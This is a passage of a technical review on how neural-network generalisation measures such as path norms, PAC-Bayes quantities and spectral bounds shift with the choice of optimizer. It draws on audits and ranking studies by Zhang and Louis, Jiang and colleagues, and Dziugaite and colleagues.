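Any excess over b/λ therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ per step. For Muon with exact orthogonalisation, b = 1 in the spectral norm, so the cap is 1/λ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the cap is 10 and the excess halves about every 350 steps. Chen and colleagues also prove that Muon converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the training loss subject to this cap, if the learning rate decays suitably and further conditions hold. Xie and Li proved a related result for AdamW in 2024, with a cap on the largest weight instead of the spectral norm. SGD has no such automatic cap because its steps grow with the gradient.

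The cap is too high to make norm-based bounds informative. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 10, the product of their norms is 10¹⁰. Keeping each norm below 1.72, the threshold in the earlier ten-layer example, would require λ of at least 0.58.

Trained weights can settle well below the cap, where growth from the updates balances the shrinkage. An AdamW step changes a K-by-C matrix by an amount roughly proportional to η√(KC) in Frobenius norm. If this change is nearly perpendicular to the existing weights, it adds about η²KC to their squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². *Weight Decay may matter more than muP* gives the resulting balance as

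‖W‖_F ≈ √(KC·η/λ)

according to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), which builds on work by Kosson and colleagues. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the norm is about 100, which corresponds to a typical weight of 0.1. Using four times the learning rate would double the norm.

The formula differs for other optimizers. For SGD, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) gives a steady state in which the ratio of the gradient norm to the weight norm is √(2λ/η), so the weight norm also depends on the size of the gradients. For Muon, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) shows that the equilibrium depends on the size of the updates and on how similar successive updates are.

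An exact Muon step on the same matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most √1,000·η ≈ 32η, compared with roughly 1,000η for Adam. With equal η and λ, Muon would therefore tend to settle at a much smaller norm. However, researchers often enlarge Muon's steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) multiplies them by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, or about 6.3 here. The difference in norm between Adam and Muon therefore depends partly on this scaling.

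The weight decay schedule also affects the norms. In the same paper's experiments with Muon at width 1,024, the typical weight size fell by about 60% from its peak during training when weight decay was constant. Scaling the weight decay during training kept the weight size nearly constant. If the spectral norms of ten layers all fell by 60%, their product would drop to about a ten-thousandth of its peak.

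### How norms grow with the training set

The choice of norm also affects how a measure changes with more data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, study linear models with more weights than training examples. They take the weight vector with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p) with 1 < p ≤ 2, among all those that fit the data exactly. Gradient descent from zero gives the solution for p = 2. Values of p closer to 1 favour solutions that concentrate their weight on a few features.

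They then measure this solution with another norm, ℓ_r, where r lies between 1 and p. Once the number of examples n is well past a transition point, the measured norm levels off if

r > 2(p − 1)

and otherwise changes as n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))). For p = 1.9, the threshold is 1.8. With ten times more data, the ℓ_1 norm grows about 2.8-fold and the ℓ_1.5 norm about 1.3-fold, while the ℓ_1.9 norm stays level. All three norms describe the same solution.

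The exponent comes from the difference in how strongly relevant and irrelevant features correlate with the targets. Over n examples, a relevant feature's total correlation is of order n, while an irrelevant feature's reaches only about √n by chance. The solution gives each feature a weight roughly proportional to its correlation raised to the power 1/(p − 1), so an irrelevant feature's weight is about n^(−1/(2(p − 1))) times that of a relevant one.

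The theorem lets the number of features grow in proportion to n, so there are about n irrelevant features. The ℓ_r norm of their weights together is about n^(1/r) times the size of a single one. Combining the two factors gives the exponent above. If the exponent is negative, the irrelevant weights' contribution vanishes as n grows, and the relevant weights, whose size converges, determine the norm. If it is positive, the many small weights eventually dominate.

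The transition can come late. In experiments with 50,000 features, of which only one was relevant, it came at about 1,400 examples for p = 1.5. For p = 1.9, the norms grew roughly as √n throughout the range tested.

Zhang and Louis prove the law for linear regression with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, Gaussian label noise and an exact fit to the data. The proof does not cover the largest-weight norm favoured by sign descent, for which p is infinite, or the spectral norm favoured by Muon, which is not an ℓ_p norm of the entries. It also does not cover classification or nonlinear networks.

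Zhang and Louis support an extension to diagonal linear networks only with experiments. In these networks, each weight of the linear model is a product of one parameter from every layer. Smaller initial parameters act like a smaller p, and after matching the initial parameter size to p, they saw the same pattern of growth and levelling off.

The learning rate also mattered when the labels were noisy. At the highest noise level, the ℓ_1.1 norm grew across the whole range of sample sizes with a learning rate of 0.1, but with 0.001 it rose and then fell back towards a plateau. Without noise, the learning rate made almost no difference. Zhang and Louis suggest that large steps and noisy gradients together act like a larger p, but they don't prove this.

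The law applies to ordinary deep networks only by analogy. It may explain why the norms in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments grew with the size of the training set, but those networks were nonlinear classifiers and have no known value of p. Zhang and Louis leave open whether such networks have a similar threshold, so the size of the optimizer's effect in them has to be measured directly.

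## How far do the values move when the optimizer changes and accuracy does not?

Switching a ResNet-50 from SGD with momentum to Adam can change its path norm by a factor of more than 10,000 while its test error changes by about one percentage point. The origin-centred PAC-Bayes measure changes by a factor of only about three, but that is still far more than it changes when random labels replace the true ones. Both results come from Zhang and Louis's audit in *Position*, which holds the data and architecture fixed and varies how the network is trained.

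### What the audit trained

The audit uses three small image datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). It covers a fully connected network and three convolutional ones: Network-in-Network, the shallowest of the three; ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as the ResNet-18 discussed earlier; and DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The two optimizers are Adam and SGD with momentum.

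Some of the evidence consists of pairs of plots that differ in one training choice. Zhang and Louis present these plots to show contrasts, so they establish that large changes happen but not how often. To measure typical changes, they trained the three convolutional architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with every combination of

- seven learning rates: 0.001, 0.0032, 0.0063, 0.01, 0.0158, 0.05 and 0.1
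- two optimizers
- two stopping rules, one ending training at the first epoch with 100% training accuracy and the other at the first epoch with a cross-entropy below 0.01.

That makes 28 settings for each pairing of dataset and architecture. They ran each setting with eight random seeds, for 224 runs per pairing and 1,344 in all.

The audit includes no runs with Muon or on language models. Zhang and Louis suggest extending it to sequence models, generative models and reinforcement learning. Zhang's doctoral thesis describes many of the same experiments, sometimes in more detail, but it is not an independent replication.

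Nearly all the measures divide by √n, where n is the number of training examples. The path norms below are therefore smaller than the ones defined earlier, by a factor of 100 when n is 10,000.

### A direct comparison on MNIST

The clearest numbers come from networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images. For each run, Zhang and Louis evaluated either the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy or the one with the best accuracy.

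| Network | Checkpoint | Optimizer | Test error | Path norm | Origin-centred PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | Adam | 1.6% | 0.173 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | SGD | 2.5% | 2,973 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Adam | 1.4% | 0.022 | 4.4 |
| Fully connected | Cross-entropy | SGD | 3.3% | 0.080 | 1.53 |
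| Fully connected | Cross-entropy | Adam | 3.4% | 0.173 | 1.21 |
| Fully connected | Accuracy | SGD | 3.2% | 0.081 | 1.54 |
| Fully connected | Accuracy | Adam | 3.1% | 0.379 | 1.19 |

For ResNet-50, the path norm under SGD is about 17,000 times its value under Adam at the first kind of checkpoint and about 135,000 times at the second. The PAC-Bayes measure differs between the two optimizers by a factor of 3.4 at both kinds of checkpoint.

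The test errors, 1.6% and 2.2%, are close but not equal, and the higher one means 38% more mistakes. Both measures are lower for the better network, which could count in their favor, but 38% more mistakes hardly justifies a 17,000-fold difference.

The results for the fully connected network weaken that defence further. Its test errors are almost identical under the two optimizers, but its path norm is two to five times larger under Adam, the reverse of the ResNet-50 result. The PAC-Bayes measure is still smaller under Adam, by a little over 20%. The network trained with Adam is therefore simpler by the PAC-Bayes measure but more complex by the path norm.

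The choice of checkpoint matters too. It changes Adam's path norm on ResNet-50 about eightfold, while SGD's stays within 1%.

Zhang and Louis then scrambled the pixels of the training and test images with independent random permutations, which destroys most of the information a network could use. ResNet-50's test error rose to 46% under SGD and 44% under Adam, close to the roughly 50% that guessing would give. A measure of generalisation should have risen sharply, but at the cross-entropy checkpoint the path norm fell from 2,980 to 117 under SGD and from 0.173 to 0.081 under Adam, and the PAC-Bayes measure fell by about a tenth under both. In the fully connected network, both measures rose, but the path norm grew by about half under SGD and 33-fold under Adam.

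### Learning curves for the path norm

A learning curve shows how a quantity changes as the training set grows. If the path norm explained generalisation, optimizers with similarly shaped test-error curves should at least have similarly shaped path-norm curves.

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images, without early stopping. Test error fell gradually in all three of these setups:

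| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm with few examples | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily, roughly as a power of n |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | falls, then rises again from about 20,000 examples |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by about four orders of magnitude |

With few examples, changing the optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the path norm by about six orders of magnitude. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten reverses this change. The optimizer's effect therefore depends on the learning rate, so one cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed offset.

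Dividing by √n explains part of the decline. Going from 100 to 50,000 examples lowers the measure 22-fold even if the weights do not change, but that is far less than a drop of four orders of magnitude. Where the measure rises under Adam, the path norm before division must be growing faster than √n. Taken alone, that part of the curve would imply that more data makes the network worse.

Dividing the path norm by the margin doesn't help. Under SGD, the normalised curve has the same shape as the raw one at about a tenth of its value, and under Adam at 0.001 it follows the raw curve closely. Zhang and Louis suggest, by analogy with their results on linear regression, that the changes in shape reflect changes in implicit bias. Zhang reports that changing only the stopping criterion made no significant qualitative difference to these curves.

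Other measures show similar reversals, though the plots for them are less dramatic:

- **Distance from initialisation.** For DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, the Frobenius distance falls and then rises under Adam but declines steadily under SGD. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Adam gives a long plateau followed by a late collapse at a rate of 0.001, and a smooth decline at 0.01.
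- **Spectral distance from initialisation.** For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the curve dips and then rises under Adam, but falls throughout under SGD.
- **Inverse margin.** For the fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a bump appears under Adam after about 1,000 examples. Under SGD there is none.
- **PAC-Bayes surrogates.** For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the curves bend under Adam and are nearly straight under SGD. Raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 also changes which surrogate is larger at the end of the curve.

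### Drift after interpolation

The value of a measure also depends on when training stops. Zhang and Louis tracked ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST epoch by epoch. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD first reached 100% training accuracy, the point of interpolation, at about epoch 27, and Adam at about epoch 114.

Under SGD, the path norm stayed near 500 and then slowly declined. In one Adam run, it rose from about 0.01 to about 1, and it kept rising after interpolation. In another, with a learning rate of 0.001, it dropped quickly at first and rose moderately after interpolation. Test error stayed on a comparable scale in all three runs.

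Zhang plots the same comparison with different values. The path norm in that plot rises from about 1 to more than 100 under Adam, and starts near 300 under SGD. The direction of the drift is the same in both versions, but the levels under Adam differ by a factor of about 100, so the direction is the more reliable finding.

The other measures behaved as follows at a learning rate of 0.01:

| Measure | After interpolation under Adam | After interpolation under SGD |
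|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | keeps growing | nearly constant |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | keeps growing | nearly constant |
| Spectral distance from initialisation | grows slowly | declines slightly |
| Origin- and initialisation-centred PAC-Bayes | grow slowly | nearly constant |
| Inverse margin | nearly constant | nearly constant, slightly lower |

Two researchers who train the same network for different lengths of time could therefore report the same parameter norm under SGD but different norms under Adam. Zhang and Louis recommend reporting the epoch of interpolation and the subsequent slope of the measure against epoch number on log-log axes. A slope of 0.5 would mean that training for ten times as many epochs multiplies the measure by about 3.2. They also propose resuming training from the same checkpoint with the other optimizer to test whether the drift changes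 sign.

They suggest that the cause may be the continued growth of the scores under cross-entropy, which Adam may amplify. The inverse margin only partly supports this explanation. If the scores kept growing substantially, the margins would grow too and the inverse margin would keep falling, but it levelled off early under both optimizers. Much of the growth under Adam may therefore be in weights that have little effect on the scores.

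A classifier's predictions on new images can still change after it reaches 100% training accuracy. Some of the drift could therefore accompany real changes in the function, even if the overall test error stays about the same.

### Label noise

Training on random labels is the standard test of whether a measure detects memorisation. Zhang and Louis merged the FashionMNIST classes into two, trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images and randomised an increasing share of the labels. Test error rises with label noise, so a useful measure should rise too.

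At a learning rate of 0.01, the origin-centred PAC-Bayes measure rose under Adam from about 3.6 to just over 4.7 as label noise increased. Under SGD it stayed between about 12 and 13 at every noise level. The increase under Adam is in the right direction, but it is only about 30% across the whole range, while switching to SGD multiplies the measure by between 2.5 and 3.6. A network trained with SGD on clean labels therefore gets a much worse value than one trained with Adam on the noisiest labels, so anyone choosing between them by this measure would pick the wrong network.

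When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the measure was near 8 and dipped slightly at intermediate noise levels, so it no longer rose consistently with the noise. The initialisation-centred measure grew strongly with label noise under Adam but only mildly under SGD.

The path norm can even reverse direction:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as label noise increases |
|---|---|---|
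| Adam | 0.01 | starts low and rises gently |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts high, drops about a hundredfold with the first noise, then levels off |
| SGD with momentum | 0.1 | starts near zero and rises |
| SGD with momentum | 0.001 | starts between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and falls |

With both optimizers, the path norm is small and rises with label noise at the larger learning rate, but is large and falls with label noise at the smaller one. Experimenters who tested only the larger rates would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether the path norm detects noisy labels from those who tested only the smaller rates.

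None of the PAC-Bayes values gives an informative bound, since a complexity term of 3.6 would only limit the error rate to 360%. The measure's failure to separate clean from noisy labels therefore matters more than how large its values are.

### Easy and hard datasets

The origin-centred PAC-Bayes measure is regarded as one of the best of its kind, so Zhang and Louis also tested whether it distinguishes datasets of different difficulty. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings and plotted the measure against the number of examples. Test error differs clearly across the three datasets, and is lowest and falls fastest on MNIST and is highest and falls slowest on CIFAR-10.

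Under both Adam and SGD, the measure took nearly the same values on all three datasets and fell at nearly the same rate. Switching from Adam to SGD raised the values slightly on all three.

One likely reason is the formula, which takes the square root of a complexity term divided by n. If that term depends mostly on the architecture and training settings, and hardly at all on the images, the curves will all fall roughly as 1/√n and nearly overlap. On any single dataset, the measure can seem to predict test error because both fall as n grows, so the failure is visible only when several datasets are plotted together.

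Zhang and Louis count this as a second form of fragility, though "insensitivity" is perhaps a better word, since the value doesn't jump when a small detail changes. Together with the label-noise result, it is a serious problem for the measure as an explanation of generalisation, because the value depends more on the choice of optimizer than on the difficulty of the task. Zhang and Louis also compute a PAC-Bayes bound without using the trained weights, and that bound ranks the datasets correctly.

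### A score for the typical change

To compare measures systematically, Zhang and Louis define a score called the conditional measure spread. For one dataset and one architecture:

1. Take every pair of runs whose test errors differ by at most δ, such as one percentage point.
2. For each pair, compute |ln C₁ − ln C₂|, where C₁ and C₂ are the two values of the measure.
3. Take the median over all the pairs.

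The difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so e raised to the score gives the typical factor by which the measure differs between equally accurate networks. A score of 0.69 means a factor of two. In the MNIST comparison above, the ResNet-50 networks with errors of 2.2% and 1.6% would count as a matching pair, and their path norms would contribute ln(2,980/0.173) ≈ 9.75.

Some of the spread comes from the random seed, because runs that differ only in seed also end at different weights. The seed-adjusted version computes one median for pairs with the same settings but different seeds, and another for pairs with different settings. It subtracts the first from the second and replaces a negative result with zero. Because the medians are on a log scale, subtracting them is the same as dividing the corresponding factors. If changing the settings typically alters a measure sixfold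 and changing the seed alters it twofold, the adjusted factor is three.

The table converts the published scores to factors. Each is the median over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

| Measure | Factor, errors within 1 point | Seed-adjusted factor, within 1 point | Factor, errors within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes, origin-centred | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
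| Inverse margin | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| PAC-Bayes, origin-centred | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| PAC-Bayes, initialisation-centred | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Path norm ÷ margin | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The adjusted factor is sometimes larger than the unadjusted one. This can happen because the unadjusted score pools all the pairs, and those that differ only in their seeds lower the median.

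Typical changes are much smaller than the extreme ones. The path norm's median factor is 2.9, compared with 17,000 in the MNIST example, partly because a median ignores how extreme the largest values are. These runs also stop at or near interpolation, before Adam has had long to enlarge the weights. The score also pools every kind of change in the settings, so a pair may differ in the learning rate or the stopping rule but not in the optimizer. The factor of 2.9 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of switching from SGD to Adam. Of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 settings, 196 involve both optimizers, but a pair counts only if its test errors match, and the published scores do not separate pairs that involve both optimizers from pairs that share one.

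The result also varies with the network. At the one-point tolerance, the path norm's factor is 1.3 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. At a five-point tolerance, the ResNet-50 factor rises to about 51. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since networks whose errors differ by five points do not generalise equally well.

The number of parameters gets a perfect score for stability, and it also passed every rescaling test earlier, but it is not a good measure of generalisation. Zhang and Louis therefore treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

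A similar caution applies to the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measures, which are the most stable of those that depend on training. Their formula sums a logarithm over the weights, and logarithms change slowly. In the earlier example with a million weights that each moved by 0.01, halving the tolerable noise σ′ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the initialisation-centred version by only about 31%, whereas halving σ in the simpler formula doubles the measure. The small spread may therefore be partly due to the formula compressing every difference, including differences that matter. Like most of the PAC-Bayes quantities in the audit, these entries are also surrogates without a guarantee, so their stability is weak evidence of how a fully evaluated bound would behave.

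### Why products of norms change so much more

Products of layer norms have much larger scores. At the one-point tolerance, the median score is 46.1 for the product of Frobenius norms and 65.5 for the product of spectral norms. Taken at face value, these scores correspond to factors of about 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁸.

These numbers are large enough to need checking, particularly since some implementations store the logarithm of the product instead of the product itself. The audit also publishes scores for a related measure that replaces the product of d norms with its d-th root, which is the geometric mean of the norms, up to a constant. If both scores are ordinary differences of logarithms, the product's score must be d times as large. The ratio does equal d for both kinds of norm and on both datasets: 7 for Network-in-Network, 58 for ResNet-50 and 242 for DenseNet-121. The conversion to factors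 is therefore correct.

The same comparison shows how depth produces the large values. These are the results for Frobenius norms on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | Norms multiplied together | Typical factor, geometric mean | Typical factor, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network | 7 | 1.6 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 | 58 | 2.0 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| DenseNet-121 | 242 | 1.8 | 5 × 10⁶² |

In all three architectures, the norm of an average layer typically differs by a factor of about two or less between equally accurate networks. Multiplied across the seven layers of the shallow network, these differences change the product of the norms 29-fold. Across the 242 layers of DenseNet-121, they change it by a factor with 63 digits. This much larger change is mainly due to the number of layers, since each layer of DenseNet-121 is almost as stable as those of the shallow network.

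The DenseNet-121 values may also have a problem. The network has 121 layers with weight matrices or filters and 121 batch normalisation layers, which add up to the figure of 242, so the calculation seems to have treated the normalisation layers as separate factors instead of merging them into adjacent layers. If so, some of the change may come from rescaling weights that feed a normalisation layer, which doesn't affect the predictions. ResNet-50 has 54 layers with weights and a count of 58, so the calculation seems to have merged nearly all of its normalisation layers. The product for ResNet-50 still changes by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁷.

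How much these factors matter depends on how the measure is used. In a norm-based bound, the product multiplies everything else, so changing the optimizer could move the bound by a factor of 10¹⁷ or more. The product and its d-th root rank networks of the same architecture identically, yet the median factor for Frobenius norms is about 10²⁰ for the product and 1.9 for the root. The spread score stays the same when a measure is multiplied by a constant but changes when the measure is raised to a power, so it cannot be used to determine which of two measures ranks networks better.

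## Do the bounds rank trained networks correctly?

Some generalisation measures rank networks fairly well on average, but none does so reliably. In a comparison of about 2,000 networks trained with three optimizers, PAC-Bayes measures tended to be lower for networks with smaller generalisation gaps, while the spectral bound tended to be higher for those networks. A later study, which used only one optimizer, looked for each measure's worst case and found that every measure ranked networks backwards in some settings.

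### 2,187 networks with the same training loss

Jiang and colleagues trained Network-in-Network models on CIFAR-10, varying seven choices: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Each choice had three options, and they trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The optimizers were SGD with momentum, Adam and RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that also divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size.

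Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded the fewer than 5% that did not reach it. If every run had lasted the same number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Even the tiny differences in loss that remained were slightly correlated with the gap. The team repeated the whole experiment five times, with very similar results, and once more on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

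### Counting the pairs in the right order

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, scores each pair of networks +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, then averages the scores over all pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, τ = 0.4 means that the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

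Consider four networks with two depths and two optimizers:

| Network | Generalisation gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, SGD | 20% | 30 |
| Shallow, Adam | 22% | 25 |
| Deep, SGD | 10% | 12 |
| Deep, Adam | 12% | 10 |

The measure correctly ranks all four pairs that differ in depth but misranks both pairs that differ only in the optimizer. The overall τ is still (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33, which looks reasonably good.

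To expose such failures, Jiang and colleagues also compute τ among networks that differ in only one setting, then average the results over the settings. In the example, τ is −1 for the optimizer and +1 for depth, which average to 0. In their data, a measure that ranked depths perfectly but was otherwise random would have an overall τ of 0.362, but an average of only 0.11 across the seven settings.

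### Changing only the optimizer

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The percentages are converted from the optimizer correlations, ignoring ties.

| Measure | τ, only the optimizer changes | Pairs ranked correctly | τ, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | −0.214 | 39% | −0.263 |
| Spectral bound | −0.131 | 43% | −0.537 |
| Path norm | 0.153 | 58% | 0.373 |
| Parameter norm | 0.187 | 59% | 0.073 |
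| Worst-case flatness, magnitude-aware | 0.297 | 65% | 0.484 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.321 | 66% | −0.297 |
| PAC-Bayes, origin-centred | 0.341 | 67% | 0.293 |
| Noisy oracle | 0.374 | 69% | 0.714 |

The noisy oracle, a baseline for comparison, ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Its low score in the optimizer column shows that changing the optimizer usually made little difference to the gap. If the gaps in every pair differed by 1.4 points, the oracle would score about 0.374. No optimizer was consistently better than the others. Ranking SGD best, then Adam, then RMSProp gave a correlation of −0.055, so a measure could not score well just by always ranking the same optimizer best.

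By this standard, the origin-centred PAC-Bayes measure nearly matched the oracle, and on SVHN it did slightly better, at 0.229 against 0.189. The spectral bound and the distance from initialisation did worse than guessing on both datasets.

However, the order of the measures depends on when training stops. When Jiang and colleagues stopped the CIFAR-10 runs at a cross-entropy of 0.1, the PAC-Bayes measure's optimizer correlation fell from 0.341 to 0.110, while that of the much simpler parameter norm rose from 0.187 to 0.272.

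The optimizers may also have been more alike than they appear. Jiang and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately, using 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for SGD and 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.0001 for Adam. They also set Adam's constant ε to 0.001, far above the common default of 10⁻⁸. When a weight's gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam divides by nearly the same number at every step and so behaves like SGD with momentum. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the equivalent SGD learning rate is 100 times Adam's, which matches the three rates used for SGD.

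If most gradients were that small late in training, SGD and Adam were nearly identical in many of the comparisons. Zhang and Louis's audit gave both optimizers the same seven learning rates, up to 0.1, although people normally use much smaller rates for Adam than for SGD. Neither study therefore gives a clean estimate of the effect of switching from well-tuned SGD to Adam with its default ε.

### Depth dominates the overall correlations

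Pairs that differ only in the optimizer make up about 0.1% of all pairs, so the overall correlations mostly reflect other choices, especially depth. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in this study, but they also had more layer norms to multiply together. When only the depth changed, the spectral bound's correlation with the gap was −0.908, so it ranked about 95% of the pairs backwards. The correlation was also negative for each of the other six choices.

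Two measures built from the same Frobenius norms can have correlations of opposite sign because they treat depth differently. The product of the norms and d times its d-th root, where d is the number of layers, rank networks of equal depth identically, so both have a correlation of 0.321 for changes of optimizer. For changes in depth, the correlation is −0.909 for the product and 0.913 for the root. Overall, it is −0.297 for the product and 0.418 for the root.

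Distance from initialisation also ranked networks incorrectly when dropout varied. More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but moved the weights further from their initial values, so the distance had a correlation of −0.833 with the gap. This contradicts theories in which solutions closer to the starting point generalise better. Jiang and colleagues checked whether weight decay was responsible, since it pulls weights towards zero, but the overall correlation was still negative among networks trained without it.

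On these networks, a larger spectral bound goes with a smaller gap, so one could reverse the bound and get a good predictor of the gap. This would be an empirical rule for networks of this kind and not a success for the theory, because the theorem behind the bound gives no reason to expect that relationship.

### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging. They argue that a theory of generalisation should make reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover, so its weakest prediction matters most. They used the same ranking task but reported each measure's performance in its worst setting.

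They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of depth, width, learning rate, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each. They then compared two combinations that differed in a single choice, such as a depth of three blocks or four. Pairing each of the ten runs at one depth with each of the ten at the other gives 100 pairs, and they computed the share of these that a measure ranked wrongly. In all, they evaluated 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs.

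Every measure had at least one comparison in which it ranked all the usable pairs backwards. In its worst setting, none was therefore better than a coin flip. This is a severe test, because one failure among thousands of comparisons is enough to give a measure the worst possible score. The pattern of failures is more informative:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. The exceptions included products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes rose with more data in shallow, narrow networks.
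- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. On SVHN alone, however, the path norm ranked every change in depth correctly.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the removal of those in which the differences in test error could be noise.

The depth results conflict with those of the earlier study. Jiang and colleagues reported a depth correlation of 0.934 for the path norm on CIFAR-10, but Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance there, even on average. They point out that the two sets of networks differ in several ways. For example, most of the earlier networks used dropout, and none of theirs did. A measure that does well on average in one collection of networks therefore may not do well in another, even with the same dataset and a similar architecture.

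Dziugaite and colleagues trained every network using SGD with a momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay, so their experiments don't show how often each measure fails when only the optimizer changes. Training networks with Adam or Muon as well could show this, but it could not make the worst-case scores any worse, since they are already at the maximum.

### How a measure can rank well and still be fragile

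Rank correlation uses only the order of values, not how far apart they are. In the audit's MNIST comparison, the ResNet-50 trained with Adam had both a lower test error and a lower path norm than the one trained with SGD. The path norm therefore ranks this pair correctly, and its score would be the same if the two path norms had differed by 1% instead of a factor of 17,000.

When two networks are almost equally accurate, their ranking may also depend on chance. For the fully connected networks in the same comparison, the path norm was higher under Adam at both checkpoints, but Adam's test error was 0.1 points higher than SGD's at one and 0.1 points lower at the other. The path norm therefore ranked the networks correctly at only one checkpoint. Over many such pairs, correct and incorrect rankings largely cancel, so the average barely reflects even a large, systematic effect of the optimizer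 on the measure.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that a measure equals the generalisation gap in percentage points, multiplied by 1 for SGD, 100 for Adam and 10,000 for RMSProp, and that gaps range from 5 to 40 points under all three. A third of all pairs of networks share an optimizer, and the measure ranks those pairs perfectly. For the other pairs, the optimizer alone decides the order, so the measure is right about half the time. Its overall τ is about 0.33, close to the path norm's 0.373. Averaged over the seven choices, its score would be about 0.86, because it scores 1 for six of them and about 0 for the optimizer. The best measure that Jiang and colleagues tested scored 0.516. Yet two networks with the same gap could have values that differ by a factor of 10,000.

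The worst-case study would not detect this kind of fragility either, even with more optimizers. Dziugaite and colleagues discard pairs of runs whose test errors are too close to tell apart, which with 10,000 test images means every pair that differs by less than about two percentage points. Zhang and Louis's strictest spread score uses only pairs within one point of each other. They therefore use different pairs, and a measure could do well under one method and badly under the other. For example, the number of parameters has a perfect spread score, but its overall τ in the 2,187-network study was −0.175.

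### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted code that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number, which should be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The contest used eight sets of networks, covering different architectures and image datasets. The networks varied in depth, dropout, weight decay and batch size, among other choices, but not in optimizer.

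The score was a form of conditional mutual information. It is the information that a measure's ordering of two networks provides about which has the larger generalisation gap, when some of their hyperparameters are already known. Conditioning on hyperparameters prevents a measure from scoring well only because it tracks depth, for instance. However, the score ignores direction, so a measure that always orders the networks wrongly scores as well as one that always orders them correctly. When Jiang and colleagues applied a similar score to their 2,187 networks, the spectral bound scored higher than the path norm, even though the spectral bound tended to rank networks backwards.

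The winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, did not use weight norms. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), they argue that these norms cannot compare networks with different architectures. One of their measures divides the spread of a hidden layer's outputs within each class by the distance between classes, so a low value means that the network has grouped the training images into compact, well-separated clusters. Another blends pairs of training images from the same class and counts how many blends the network misclassifies. A network trained on random labels should do badly on this test, because a blend of two images with the same random label may look nothing like either.

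The blending measure depends only on the network's predictions, so none of the weight rescalings described earlier can change it. The clustering measure stays the same if all of a layer's outputs grow by the same factor, but it can change if only one unit is rescaled. The competition did not vary the optimizer, so it doesn't show whether either measure is stable when the optimizer changes. Neither measure comes with a guarantee, so they are alternatives to norm-based measures for predicting generalisation, but not for bounding it.

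### Measures learned from data

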